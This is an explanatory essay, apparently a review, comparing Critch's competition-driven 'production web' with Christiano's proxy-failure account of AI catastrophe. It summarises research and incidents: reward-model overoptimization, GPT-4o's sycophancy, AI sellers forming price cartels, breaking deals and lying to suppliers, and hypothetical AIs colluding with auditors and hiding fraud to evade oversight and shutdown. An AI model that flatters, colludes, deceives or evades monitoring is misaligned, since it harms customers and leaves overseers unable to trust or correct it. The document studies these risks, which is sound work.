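Auto-CEOs that can negotiate complicated trades could presumably also negotiate a slowdown. One commenter asked why some of them wouldn't propose this to their boards and then approach other companies, many of which would want the same deal. Kosoy similarly argued that people whose AIs were faithful but bad at cooperating could ask them to design more cooperative ones. The AIs would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same.

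Critch replied that AI systems might bargain successfully over simple objectives but not complicated ones. They could agree on trades that increase production, but not on how to safeguard human values. He and Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

An AI doesn't need to be good at bargaining to warn its board. If you tell an assistant not to interrupt you, you still expect to hear about a fire. Critch's auto-CEO may warn the board about the drift in its decisions, so it's hard to see why it wouldn't also warn them that everyone on the board would soon die, unless it was already badly misaligned or didn't foresee the deaths. The board would then know what it needed to stop, though it might still be unable to stop the other companies.

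Another commenter gave a more precise version of Critch's idea. In it, two AIs each have a goal that is 90% human values and 10% control of resources. They learn to play Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the only equilibrium is ruthless competition for resources, they make the Earth uninhabitable even though each is mostly aligned.

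In the simplest case, each AI would take an action that reduces people's welfare by one unit only if it gained more than nine units of control, so the example works only if such large gains are possible. The commenter also objected that AIs so bad at bargaining would probably be bad at acquiring resources too, and that an AI that did only what it expected people to approve of wouldn't adopt such a strategy.

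### How quickly do careful owners fall behind?

Critch claimed more broadly that organizations with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to outcompete those with other goals, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano agreed that competition favors such acquisitive organizations but thought the effect was far too slow to matter.

Christiano's example was an owner who saves 95% of their income while the average owner saves 99%. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, this owner's wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900. Their share of the economy has fallen to 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69%, of its starting value. That is a smaller fall than Christiano's estimate of "about half". On this assumption, the share wouldn't halve until the economy had grown about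 28 million-fold.

The result is very different for an owner who saves much less.

| Share of income saved | Growth in the owner's wealth | Final share of the economy, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

The last row matters because Christiano put the current global savings rate at about 25%. If people kept saving at that rate while others saved 99%, they would lose almost their entire share of the economy. They would still be ten times richer than before, which might be plenty if everything became cheaper to make. But the supply of farmland can't grow 10,000-fold, so its price could rise with the rest of the economy and leave these savers unable to afford it.

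The argument therefore depends on how many resources it takes to provide for people and whether that amount grows along with the economy. Christiano thought that keeping everyone safe at their current quality of life would take only a small fraction of the economy's resources.

Suppose two owners start with the same wealth. One saves all their income, while the other begins by spending half of theirs on looking after people. If the second owner always spends half, they will have only 1% as much as the first by the time the first is 10,000 times richer than at the start. If they instead keep spending the original amount, they will have about 50% as much, because that amount soon becomes a trivial part of their income.

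The cost of feeding a stable population is closer to fixed, at least if land prices don't rise too much, but cleaning the air and water would cost more and more if pollution grew with production. Christiano considered whether keeping the environment habitable could become very expensive relative to the economy, and found no version of this plausible. If Christiano was wrong, Critch's ending looks much more likely.

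Christiano added that taxes normally move much more wealth from high savers to low savers than these differences in saving move the other way. Countries with low taxes might gradually gain on the others, but he thought this would be slower still, and small compared with what countries seize from each other in war. He thought competition was more likely to do harm through war, or through a space race in which nobody's property was secure. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried that before then, short-sighted organizations that seek only power might quickly outcompete the rest.

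### Could a careless culture spread because others copy it?

Christiano asked what would give those organizations their early advantage. In reply, Critch described two competing cultures, A and B, which both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. A subculture develops within A that cares more about efficient business than about those values, but the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The subculture builds fully automated companies, which make A more productive than B. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer suppress the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow in order to keep up.

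In this scenario, people who don't care much about preserving humanity gradually gain power, until they lose control of their own existence as well. Their AIs are aligned with them throughout. The scenario answers Christiano better than the auto-CEO does because it doesn't require any AI to neglect its operator. It also resembles Critch's 2024 account, in which some people willingly accept machines as humanity's successors.

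Christiano replied that Critch hadn't explained why the subculture would outcompete B. He argued that people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money to have more influence later. If the subculture gets ahead by using misaligned AI that B refuses to use, the problem is still one of alignment. If it gets ahead by saving more, its advantage is too small to outcompete B.

Wei Dai had suggested a third possibility, that groups with unified values might coordinate better than groups with mixed values and so outcompete them. For example, people who want the same thing can freely share research that they might otherwise withhold while negotiating. Critch thought this was an important part of his story. He added that the easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to invest in the subculture's organizations or copy them. This would create more power-seeking organizations,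 whose shared aim would help them work together.

Copying can spread an advantage, but B has no reason to copy the subculture unless the subculture already has an advantage. Christiano also thought Wei Dai's argument was a poor fit for the production web, where companies compete with each other for profit. In his example, American widget companies that gave their best ideas to Chinese ones would do worse than American companies that sold theirs, so competition would weed them out. Selling the ideas would also benefit the United States. He asked Critch for one concrete form of cooperation that would let the production-maximizing parts of the two countries overwhelm the rest.

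Critch suggested that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both benefited. This is plausible when each buys from the other, but two companies faithful to their owners would make the same deal, and the owners would gain from it.

He also suggested that the fastest and simplest parts of a company would be the ones that become good at bargaining, and that they would be less aligned with human existence than the company as a whole. They would grow until they took over the company, while each of their decisions individually looked good for it. For example, a purchasing department that makes excellent deals might gradually come to run the company, even though it is only good at buying things. This sounds a lot like a proxy failure, because part of the company pursues a simpler goal instead of the company's overall goal. Christiano's request for a concrete mechanism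 went largely unanswered, and Critch said he would try to clear up the main confusions in a new post.

### Would honest advisers be enough?

Carl Shulman had a different reason to doubt the story. He thought the world's most powerful governments would stop the production web. He pointed out that in 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion, and China had over $14 trillion. These countries were willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They had also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

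If government leaders had AI advisers that didn't blatantly lie about an approaching extermination, they would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought this would motivate them much more than climate change does. Within each country, the advisers could help officials catch any AI company that tried to overthrow the government. Internationally, only a handful of powers would need to agree, and they could slow down a lot while staying ahead of everyone else.

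This is a good reply to version 1c of the production web, in which countries relax their rules because others have done so. A few great powers could force the more lenient countries to comply. Shulman acknowledged that this might change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was and gave his own estimates. Critch saw a 10% or greater chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out against its will. He saw at most about a 3% chance of a takeover in a world with a single dominant power. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years because AI researchers were discussing the risks more openly and governments were under pressure to regulate. In 2024, he gave a much higher estimate of about 50% for a slightly different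 scenario.

Shulman conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it very hard to believe that competition between company boards could lead to extinction without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments. He thought reasonably good alignment would eliminate most of the risk. In his view, competition matters mainly because it leads people to give badly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

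One commenter proposed a disaster in which the AIs are mostly aligned but incompetent. Leaders let AI systems make military decisions because they wrongly believe the systems are good at it. The systems commit to retaliating automatically and sincerely persuade the leaders that this is the safest strategy. Then an incident sets off a war, and either it moves too fast for the leaders to stop or they decide that the AIs are still their best chance of winning.

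Shulman didn't think leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. If AI was powerful enough for leaders to trust it with nuclear weapons, he expected it to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of using them. The commenter replied that leaders might see AI do better than people in many areas and assume it was also better at forecasting this risk. Competition might discourage them from testing it properly. Leaders have also trusted overconfident military bureaucracies in the past.

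Unlike the "Automated War" story, this version doesn't need AIs that refuse to stand down. It doesn't need a proxy either, because the systems really are trying to protect their countries. Of the cases in the exchange, it most clearly shows competing AI systems causing a disaster without a proxy failure. But it isn't much like a production web, because nobody loses their economic role and the AIs have to be bad at predicting what matters most.

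### What the exchange settled and what it left open

Rohin Shah thought Critch's and Christiano's stories were quite similar when he reviewed them for his *Alignment Newsletter*. Critch presented his story more as a coordination failure, and Christiano presented his as a failure of intent alignment. But Shah thought each story relied on both failures, and that neither would be very plausible if people eliminated or greatly reduced either one.

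Critch agreed. Christiano had also listed several ways to prevent the catastrophe in his 2021 story, including building aligned AI, anticipating the outcome and making deals to avoid it, and having a sufficiently competent world government. Some of these would solve a coordination problem. Shah's view applies to the whole stories, including their catastrophic endings. Smaller harms can come from just one of the two failures, as with the reservoir's faithful AIs and the clinic that has no rivals.

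The production web is more than a proxy failure repeated across many firms. The exchange made it fairly clear that Critch's production web includes misaligned AI in every company, but competition can also stop a board from correcting an AI that it knows is getting less faithful, much as competition kept the two rival clinics using a bad measure.

One commenter thought the two stories differed only in terminology, because Critch called the AIs aligned in some relevant sense and Christiano called them misaligned. This is largely true of the auto-CEO, whose behaviour they described in much the same way. But they also had an empirical disagreement about how much a company loses by being careful. Christiano thought aligned AI would make this loss so small that competition would hardly matter, though he thought AI posed other extinction risks that intent alignment wouldn't solve.

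Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how reliable AI has to be before companies use it. Critch had previously argued that reliability was by far the most important factor in these decisions, and Christiano thought this was inconsistent with a story in which boards give up reliability to go faster. Critch replied that companies wait only until an AI is reliable enough to benefit their own stakeholders, which may not be reliable enough to keep humanity safe. Christiano also doubted that commercial incentives would produce safe AI, since many customers would be happy with a system that only appeared to do a good job. They left the question unresolved, partly because companies keep so much about their plans and standards confidential.

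The other important gap is that Critch didn't estimate how much business a company would gain early on by skipping check-ins. Christiano's savings example gives a rough idea of what a careful owner loses, but only over the long run. A board might be able to keep its check-ins if they cost 1% of the company's sales, but probably not if they cost half.

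## Which warning signs would tell the two apart?

A regulator who finds that an automated industry is harming people needs to know why, because better measurement would help at the clinic but not at the reservoir. The two mechanisms should produce different warning signs while people can still act. Most of the events in the table come from Critch's or Christiano's stories, but neither author presented them as things to monitor, so treating them as warning signs is an inference. An *independent measure* is a measure of the desired outcome that was not used to train or reward the system.

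| Sign | Suggests | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers see the harm but say they can't stop alone | Competition | Critch's boards and governments |
| Firms cut check-ins to go faster | Competition | Critch's automated chief executive |
| Automated firms sell mostly to one another | Competition | All of Critch's versions |
| Countries loosen rules to attract automated firms | Competition | Critch's version 1c |
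| Reported results improve while an independent measure stalls or falls | Bad proxy | Inferred from Christiano's examples |
| Audits pass while complaints grow | Bad proxy | Inferred from Christiano's examples |
| Each fix adds another metric | Bad proxy | Christiano's 2021 story |

All of these warning signs can have innocent explanations. An engineer who adds a metric after a failure is usually doing good work, and a company might cut check-ins because its AI has stopped making mistakes. How worrying the cut is depends on what people knew when they made it. The board in Critch's story cuts check-ins after a warning that decisions will get worse, which is very different from cutting them after a year without errors.

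Trade among automated firms is a weak sign of a production web, because it happens in Christiano's story too. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories, and some regulators adopt whatever policies AI-assisted lobbyists push. But people in that story readily accept a safeguard if it won't make them less competitive, and they can tell in advance whether it will. A record of rejected safeguards would therefore help tell the two apart. If people turned down good ones for fear of falling behind, competition is part of the cause, even if the harm began with a bad metric.

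A low number of complaints is also weak evidence that all is well, especially if the suspected system counts them. The police in Christiano's 2019 story coerce people who complain, and most people in his 2021 story are content until very late.

### Do the people in charge know?

The most useful test is whether the people in charge know about the harm. The clinic's operator doesn't, while the reservoir's owners may. An investigator could show the people in charge an independent measure. If they are surprised and change what they are doing, the likely cause is a bad proxy.

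If they knew and carried on, they may be unable to stop alone, or they may be profiting from harm to other people. To find out which, the investigator could propose a rule that binds every rival. The reservoir owners would be expected to support a ban on expansion if they bear all the harm themselves, and to oppose it if half of the harm falls on outsiders.

Companies' statements about competitive pressure are weak evidence, because "our rivals leave us no choice" is a convenient excuse. Better evidence would be whether they support a rule when a regulator proposes one, and what happened to the sales of any firm that slowed down.

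The investigator should also question whoever pays. In the case of the two rival clinics, the test would point to competition, although informing the insurer could be enough to solve the problem.

The test works best early, because the two stories become more alike as they go on. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the firms become opaque even to their own boards. In the fast version, 1d, automated organizations run anonymous news sites that present them favourably, and they give homeowners cars and yachts to prevent opposition. For a while, few people other than well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice how much of the economy these organizations influence.

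Christiano's characters come to feel that they can't stop alone. They still understand enough to shut the new factories down, but their AI systems can show them convincing forecasts of what would happen if China didn't do the same. Late in either story, the people in charge might therefore tell an investigator that they aren't sure what is going on and couldn't stop it by themselves. AI might even have supplied those answers, since human chief executives in the 2021 story can talk as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants give them talking points.

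### Why accidents are hard to interpret

A *warning shot* is a small or medium-sized accident that reveals a problem with AI before a much larger disaster. SammyDMartin and Clarke expected more of these accidents, or worse ones, in Christiano's 2021 story than in Part I of his 2019 story. They compare a training objective to a window on the world, made up of things like camera feeds, human ratings and unemployment figures, and the AI tries to make everything in the window look good.

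In Part I, people can clearly observe much of what happens, so most accidents would look bad to them and the systems avoid causing such accidents. In the 2021 story, people can observe less, and more can go wrong without their seeing it, as when a factory colludes with its auditors.

The production web's window is even narrower, because firms train their systems on little besides output. By the same reasoning, it should produce even more accidents, and very strong competition would explain why firms continue despite them. Frequent, visible accidents that don't change how firms operate would therefore suggest competition. We could infer much less from a lack of accidents, since Part I has few of them and still ends with people losing control.

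This reasoning assumes that companies deploy AI systems before the systems can foresee that an accident would get them shut down. SammyDMartin and Clarke thought this plausible because companies want to profit as soon as they can. But if AI systems could plan far ahead from the start, the factory's AI and the auditor's AI might both work out that people would eventually discover the fraud. The two systems would then wait until they were powerful enough to get away with it, and developers would see no accident.

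Patches could also make accidents rarer without making the systems safer. If a developer penalizes every fraud that people discover, a system may learn to avoid discovery instead of to be honest. The delay also leaves more time for training to produce systems with hidden goals.

Visible accidents might persuade people to slow down, but SammyDMartin and Clarke also considered that small disasters might leave society less able to respond. AI advisers might mislead politicians and spread disinformation, surveillance systems might fail and need replacing, and autonomous weapons might malfunction. If these accidents damaged public trust and the institutions needed to coordinate a response, the damage could outweigh the value of the warning.

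### Are people already checking less?

Code review is an everyday kind of check-in. Before a change goes into a company's software, a colleague usually reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year.

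By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, and review changed a lot as a result.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
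| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment on it | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

This fits the warning sign that firms cut check-ins for speed, but it doesn't show that rivals forced the company to do it. The company's own management set the target, and He and colleagues didn't measure competitive pressure. They found that AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. That gives a rough idea of how human review can slow a company down, but not of how many sales the company would lose.

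The same company is also a test for proxy failure, because it had made the number of pull requests its official productivity target. Developers could have raised the number by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

The reported results improved, and the available measures outside the target didn't show the worsening that would suggest a bad proxy. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

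He and colleagues did not directly measure defects, incidents or how hard the code would be to maintain, so their measures could rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slower one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, but it isn't clear whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on developers' use of it, so results at other firms may be quite different.

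### What to count in trade between AI agents

It's less obvious what to count when looking for automated firms that sell mostly to one another. Counting deals between AI agents would be misleading, because when a family's shopping agent buys bread from a bakery's sales agent, people still eat the bread. Sales between companies aren't a good guide either, because a steelworks sells nearly everything to other companies, yet much of its steel ends up in cars and kitchens.

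An investigator would have to follow goods along the supply chain to see how much eventually reaches people, and find out whether the firms could survive if people stopped buying. Critch gave no figure for either, so readers can't tell from his story how much trade among automated firms should cause alarm. In version 1a, auditors also lose the paper trail just as this trade grows, which makes the warning sign harder to read.

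### A model of the race between oversight and capability

EleutherAI, an AI research group, has built a mathematical model of whether people can keep overseeing AI as it does more of the work of building new AI. The model divides this work into cooperative and uncooperative parts. Work is uncooperative if a good enough later audit would flag it and it tends to produce new systems with the same faults.

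Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative systems also reproduce themselves, as effectively as cooperative ones in the model's central estimate. New uncooperative work equals leakage plus this reproduction, with the total multiplied by the fraction of problems people haven't fixed.

People can fix only what they observe. If *m* is the stock of monitoring methods and *e* is the stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape them, people observe a fraction *m*/(*m* + *e*) of misbehaviour. Uncooperative systems increase *e* by finding new ways to avoid detection. Automation also increases *e*, even when nobody is trying to hide anything, because larger and more complicated systems are harder to inspect.

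The observed rate of misbehaviour is the true rate multiplied by the fraction that audits catch. EleutherAI's model starts with a true rate of 5% and assumes that audits catch half of the misbehaviour, so the observed rate is 2.5%. If the true rate doubled to 10% while the fraction caught fell to a quarter, the observed rate would still be 2.5%.

In the central case, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. But the inputs are very uncertain, so EleutherAI also ran the model with many different values, and about 35% of the runs ended well. The observed rate partly predicts which runs end well.

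| When someone checks the observed rate | Chance of a good outcome if it is at or below today's level | Chance if it is above today's level |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes as much as people to building AI | 60% | 29% |
| AI contributes five times as much as people | 79% | 22% |

Even so, for every good run there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's rate indefinitely. A low rate therefore can't show that things are going well, though a rising rate is still a useful warning.

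EleutherAI suggests testing old AI models with new audits. If each new audit finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the earlier audits missed some. Once new audits stop finding more, they have probably found most of it. In documents that Anthropic, an AI company, publishes about its models, EleutherAI found signs that newer audits were still finding more. This check always lags behind the newest systems, and it works only if developers keep their old models and audits and people keep inventing better audits. By the end of Christiano's 2021 story, people can no longer invent better ones.

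The model treats all misbehaviour as if it could spread to later systems, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5% instead of 25%. The model also holds the leakage rate constant and assumes society doesn't change its policies in response to what it sees. EleutherAI had only weak evidence for several of the most important inputs, including how easily uncooperative systems reproduce.

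The model includes no rival companies, and EleutherAI didn't try to cover gradual disempowerment. The model can show what happens when oversight falls behind, but not whether developers let it fall behind because of competition or because they trusted their audits.

### Record harvests and worse diets

Suppose a region's automated food suppliers report record output, but doctors find that diets are getting worse. Total output has risen from 100 units to 130, while fresh food purchases have fallen from 36 units to 24. At least two things could explain this.

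| | Last year | This year, if suppliers pursue weight | This year, if suppliers sell to other automated firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Sold to people | 90 | 120 | 60 |
| Fresh food sold to people | 36 | 24 | 24 |

In the first case, the suppliers have switched to heavy, starchy crops because they measure success by weight. People buy more food than before, but less of it is fresh. In the second case, more than half of the harvest goes to other automated firms, which might turn it into fuel or plastics. Total output and the decline in fresh food are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, officials would have to find out how much of the harvest people are buying.

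They should first check that the record harvest exists, by weighing food in the warehouses instead of relying on the suppliers' reports. They should also check for causes unrelated to the suppliers' behavior. For example, people might be eating worse because their wages have fallen.

These observations would suggest a bad proxy:

- Managers are surprised by the doctors' findings and change what they grow.
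- A supplier with no rivals in its district has the same problem.
- Diets have become worse mainly in ways that the suppliers don't measure.
- Officials have already added targets, such as vitamin content, and suppliers have met each one without any improvement in people's health.

These would suggest competition:

- Managers already knew, and can name a supplier that kept growing vegetables and lost its contracts.
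- Suppliers stopped consulting dietitians because it delayed orders.
- Other automated firms are outbidding people for crops or farmland.
- Nearby regions have relaxed their food rules, and suppliers are moving there.
- Suppliers support a nutrition standard as long as it applies to all of them.

Officials might find signs of both, for example if supermarkets pay by weight. The officials should then show the doctors' findings to the supermarkets as well.

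If the cause were still unclear, officials could give the findings to suppliers in one district, and in another both give suppliers the findings and impose a common nutrition standard. An improvement in both districts would suggest that the suppliers hadn't known. If diets improved only under the standard, the suppliers must have had a reason not to act on the findings alone. They might have feared losing business to rivals, or bad food might have been more profitable.

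## What have experiments and deployed systems shown about each mechanism?

The evidence so far comes from settings much smaller than a region's food supply. Researchers have trained single models against imperfect scores, studied how people rate the chatbots they use, and put a few AI sellers into simulated markets. Proxy-optimization failure is easier to test than production-web failure because an experiment on it doesn't need to include rivals.

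### Training one model against an imperfect score

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a language model is trained too heavily to raise this score. They needed a very large number of judgements, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, and scored those answers with the gold model.

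The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score was still going up. This happened with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards higher-scoring answers. It also happened when the researchers left the model alone and just picked the highest-scoring of many answers. For reinforcement learning, the curve follows the formula

R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the gold score, and d is how far training has moved the model's answers from where they started, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero when log d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far. For example, α = 3 and β = 1 give these values:

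| Distance from the original model (d) | Gain in the gold score (R) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6.5 |
| 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 15 | 4.4 |
| 20.1 | 0 |
| 30 | −12.0 |

A developer who stopped at 7.4 would keep the whole gain, but couldn't tell when to stop from the proxy score alone. More human feedback might move the peak further out, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the amount of feedback changes the curve.

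Some newer training methods don't use a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods well when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the gold score. Models trained this way tend to exploit simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, a small example of a patch that removes one visible fault but leaves the underlying problem.

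These experiments isolate the proxy mechanism because they involve no rivals and the experimenters always know the gold score. They also show the rise and fall in trained language models, whereas the theorem on omitted attributes shows it only in an abstract world. But the "true" goal is just another model's score, and anyone with access to that score can stop optimizing before it falls. People in Christiano's stories eventually have no comparable score to check.

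### When users like the wrong answers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

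OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the user results were positive. It began the release on 24 April and was restoring the previous version by 28 April.

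This looks like a proxy failure. The testers' impressions were an independent measure that disagreed with the ratings, and OpenAI changed course within days of understanding the problem. However, OpenAI has many competitors, so the incident doesn't show what a company without rivals would have done. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention competition as a cause, and in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both are the company's own accounts, and neither includes a test in which OpenAI removed only the user ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

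In a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could disempower the user. These were conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users apparently sent unchanged. Severe risks were most often to people's beliefs, and these appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

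The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's actions or value judgements, often because the person expressed regret. But ratings were still above average when someone had adopted a false belief. Users' ratings therefore seem to reflect only harms that users notice, and perhaps only some of those.

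This resembles the gap in Christiano's stories between what looks good and what is good, but it doesn't show that training on ratings causes harm. The users who leave ratings aren't typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer to the same question. Risky conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why.

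In one experiment that bears on the cause, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected the highest-scoring answers using a preference model, which is a reward model of the kind used to train Claude. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Selecting with the preference model therefore didn't clearly reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers, but it didn't counteract that preference either. Choosing among 32 answers is a much weaker form of optimization than a full training run.

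### AI agents sharing a fishery

The overfishing example has been a popular test for groups of AI agents. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a renewable resource, such as a stock of fish. The standard version has five agents, all running on the same language model. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, and then they talk. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock collapses first.

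Most of the models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22%. The resource lasted about four months longer when a prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the prompt, which tells agents that the resource will shrink next month "if everyone takes more than" a stated amount.

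That improvement suggests that competition wasn't the whole problem. The owners of the eight firms at the reservoir know what will happen and expand anyway, so a reminder wouldn't change their decision. The fishing agents may have failed partly because they didn't think ahead, as Piatti and colleagues suspected. But the reminder might also have nudged agents to behave as they would want others to behave. Giving them an ordinary forecast of the stock, without the word "everyone", would help separate these explanations.

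The original study's models are now old. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim with somewhat newer ones, including GPT-4.1, in groups of three and five, and varies how the agents relate to each other and who is connected to whom. Every group still runs on a single model, so that differences in ability don't confuse the results. This makes the groups less like a production web, where rival companies would probably use different systems. GovSim's agents also can't use a large catch to buy more boats and drive the others out of business, which is how competition removes careful firms in Critch's story.

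### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs a test that is closer to a market. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business by itself for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored on how much money it has at the end. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

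In an Arena round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 over five runs on its own. (The trade magazine piece *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents that figure as a result of the competition, but TechFeed lists the two results separately.)

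According to a TechCrunch report quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), the models were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. One of them, Sol, proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

The agreed price was 43% above cost, which was bad for customers, and they saved a cent when Sol broke the agreement. Competition therefore helped people here, but it harms them in the production web. This makes the episode evidence about whether automated firms can cooperate, and only indirect evidence about a race that none of them can leave. Critch thought that AI systems might manage simple bargains but fail at complicated ones about human values. However, Sol immediately broke an agreement on a minimum price, which is about as simple as a bargain can be.

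Claude Opus 4.6, which earned just over $8,000 on average when it ran a business alone, also formed a cartel in an earlier round of the Arena, Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later model that took part in fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but also earned less, both alone and against rivals. However, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, the next model the company examined, was the only model to initiate price collusion against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

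If honest models earn less, companies have a reason to choose dishonest ones, and those that refuse may lose business. That would be an important step in a production-web story. But models differ in many ways besides honesty. Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate test, so it may have earned less because it was less capable.

Some of the bad behaviour can occur without rival vending machines. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. A model could tell the same lie in the solo version, where it also has to bargain with suppliers. The instruction to make as much money as possible may be enough to cause it.

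### Sellers that cooperate against their customers

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that much simpler pricing programs could also learn to charge more than the competitive price in a repeated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of how much reward each one brings. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues asked whether language models would also reach such prices without any instruction to collude.

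Language models can also divide up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms sold several products and each chose how much to supply. The firms could remember past rounds but couldn't talk to each other, yet they still specialized in different products. The same paper describes research by Affonso (2026) in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. This left customers worse off, though nobody had made an agreement. The result weakens the hope that people could rely on faithful AIs to look after their interests, because a faithful AI may still be easy to fool.

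Real companies may collude less well than these results suggest, since most experiments use nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that collusion is harder to sustain when some firms are more patient than others. A firm that cares mostly about this month's profit gains more by undercutting the rest. Such differences would also make it harder to sustain agreements that protect people, and might prevent companies from agreeing on a slowdown at all.

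### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, aimed to study competition and training together. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that won more votes. In a second method, which generally worked a little better, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people had thought of both versions.

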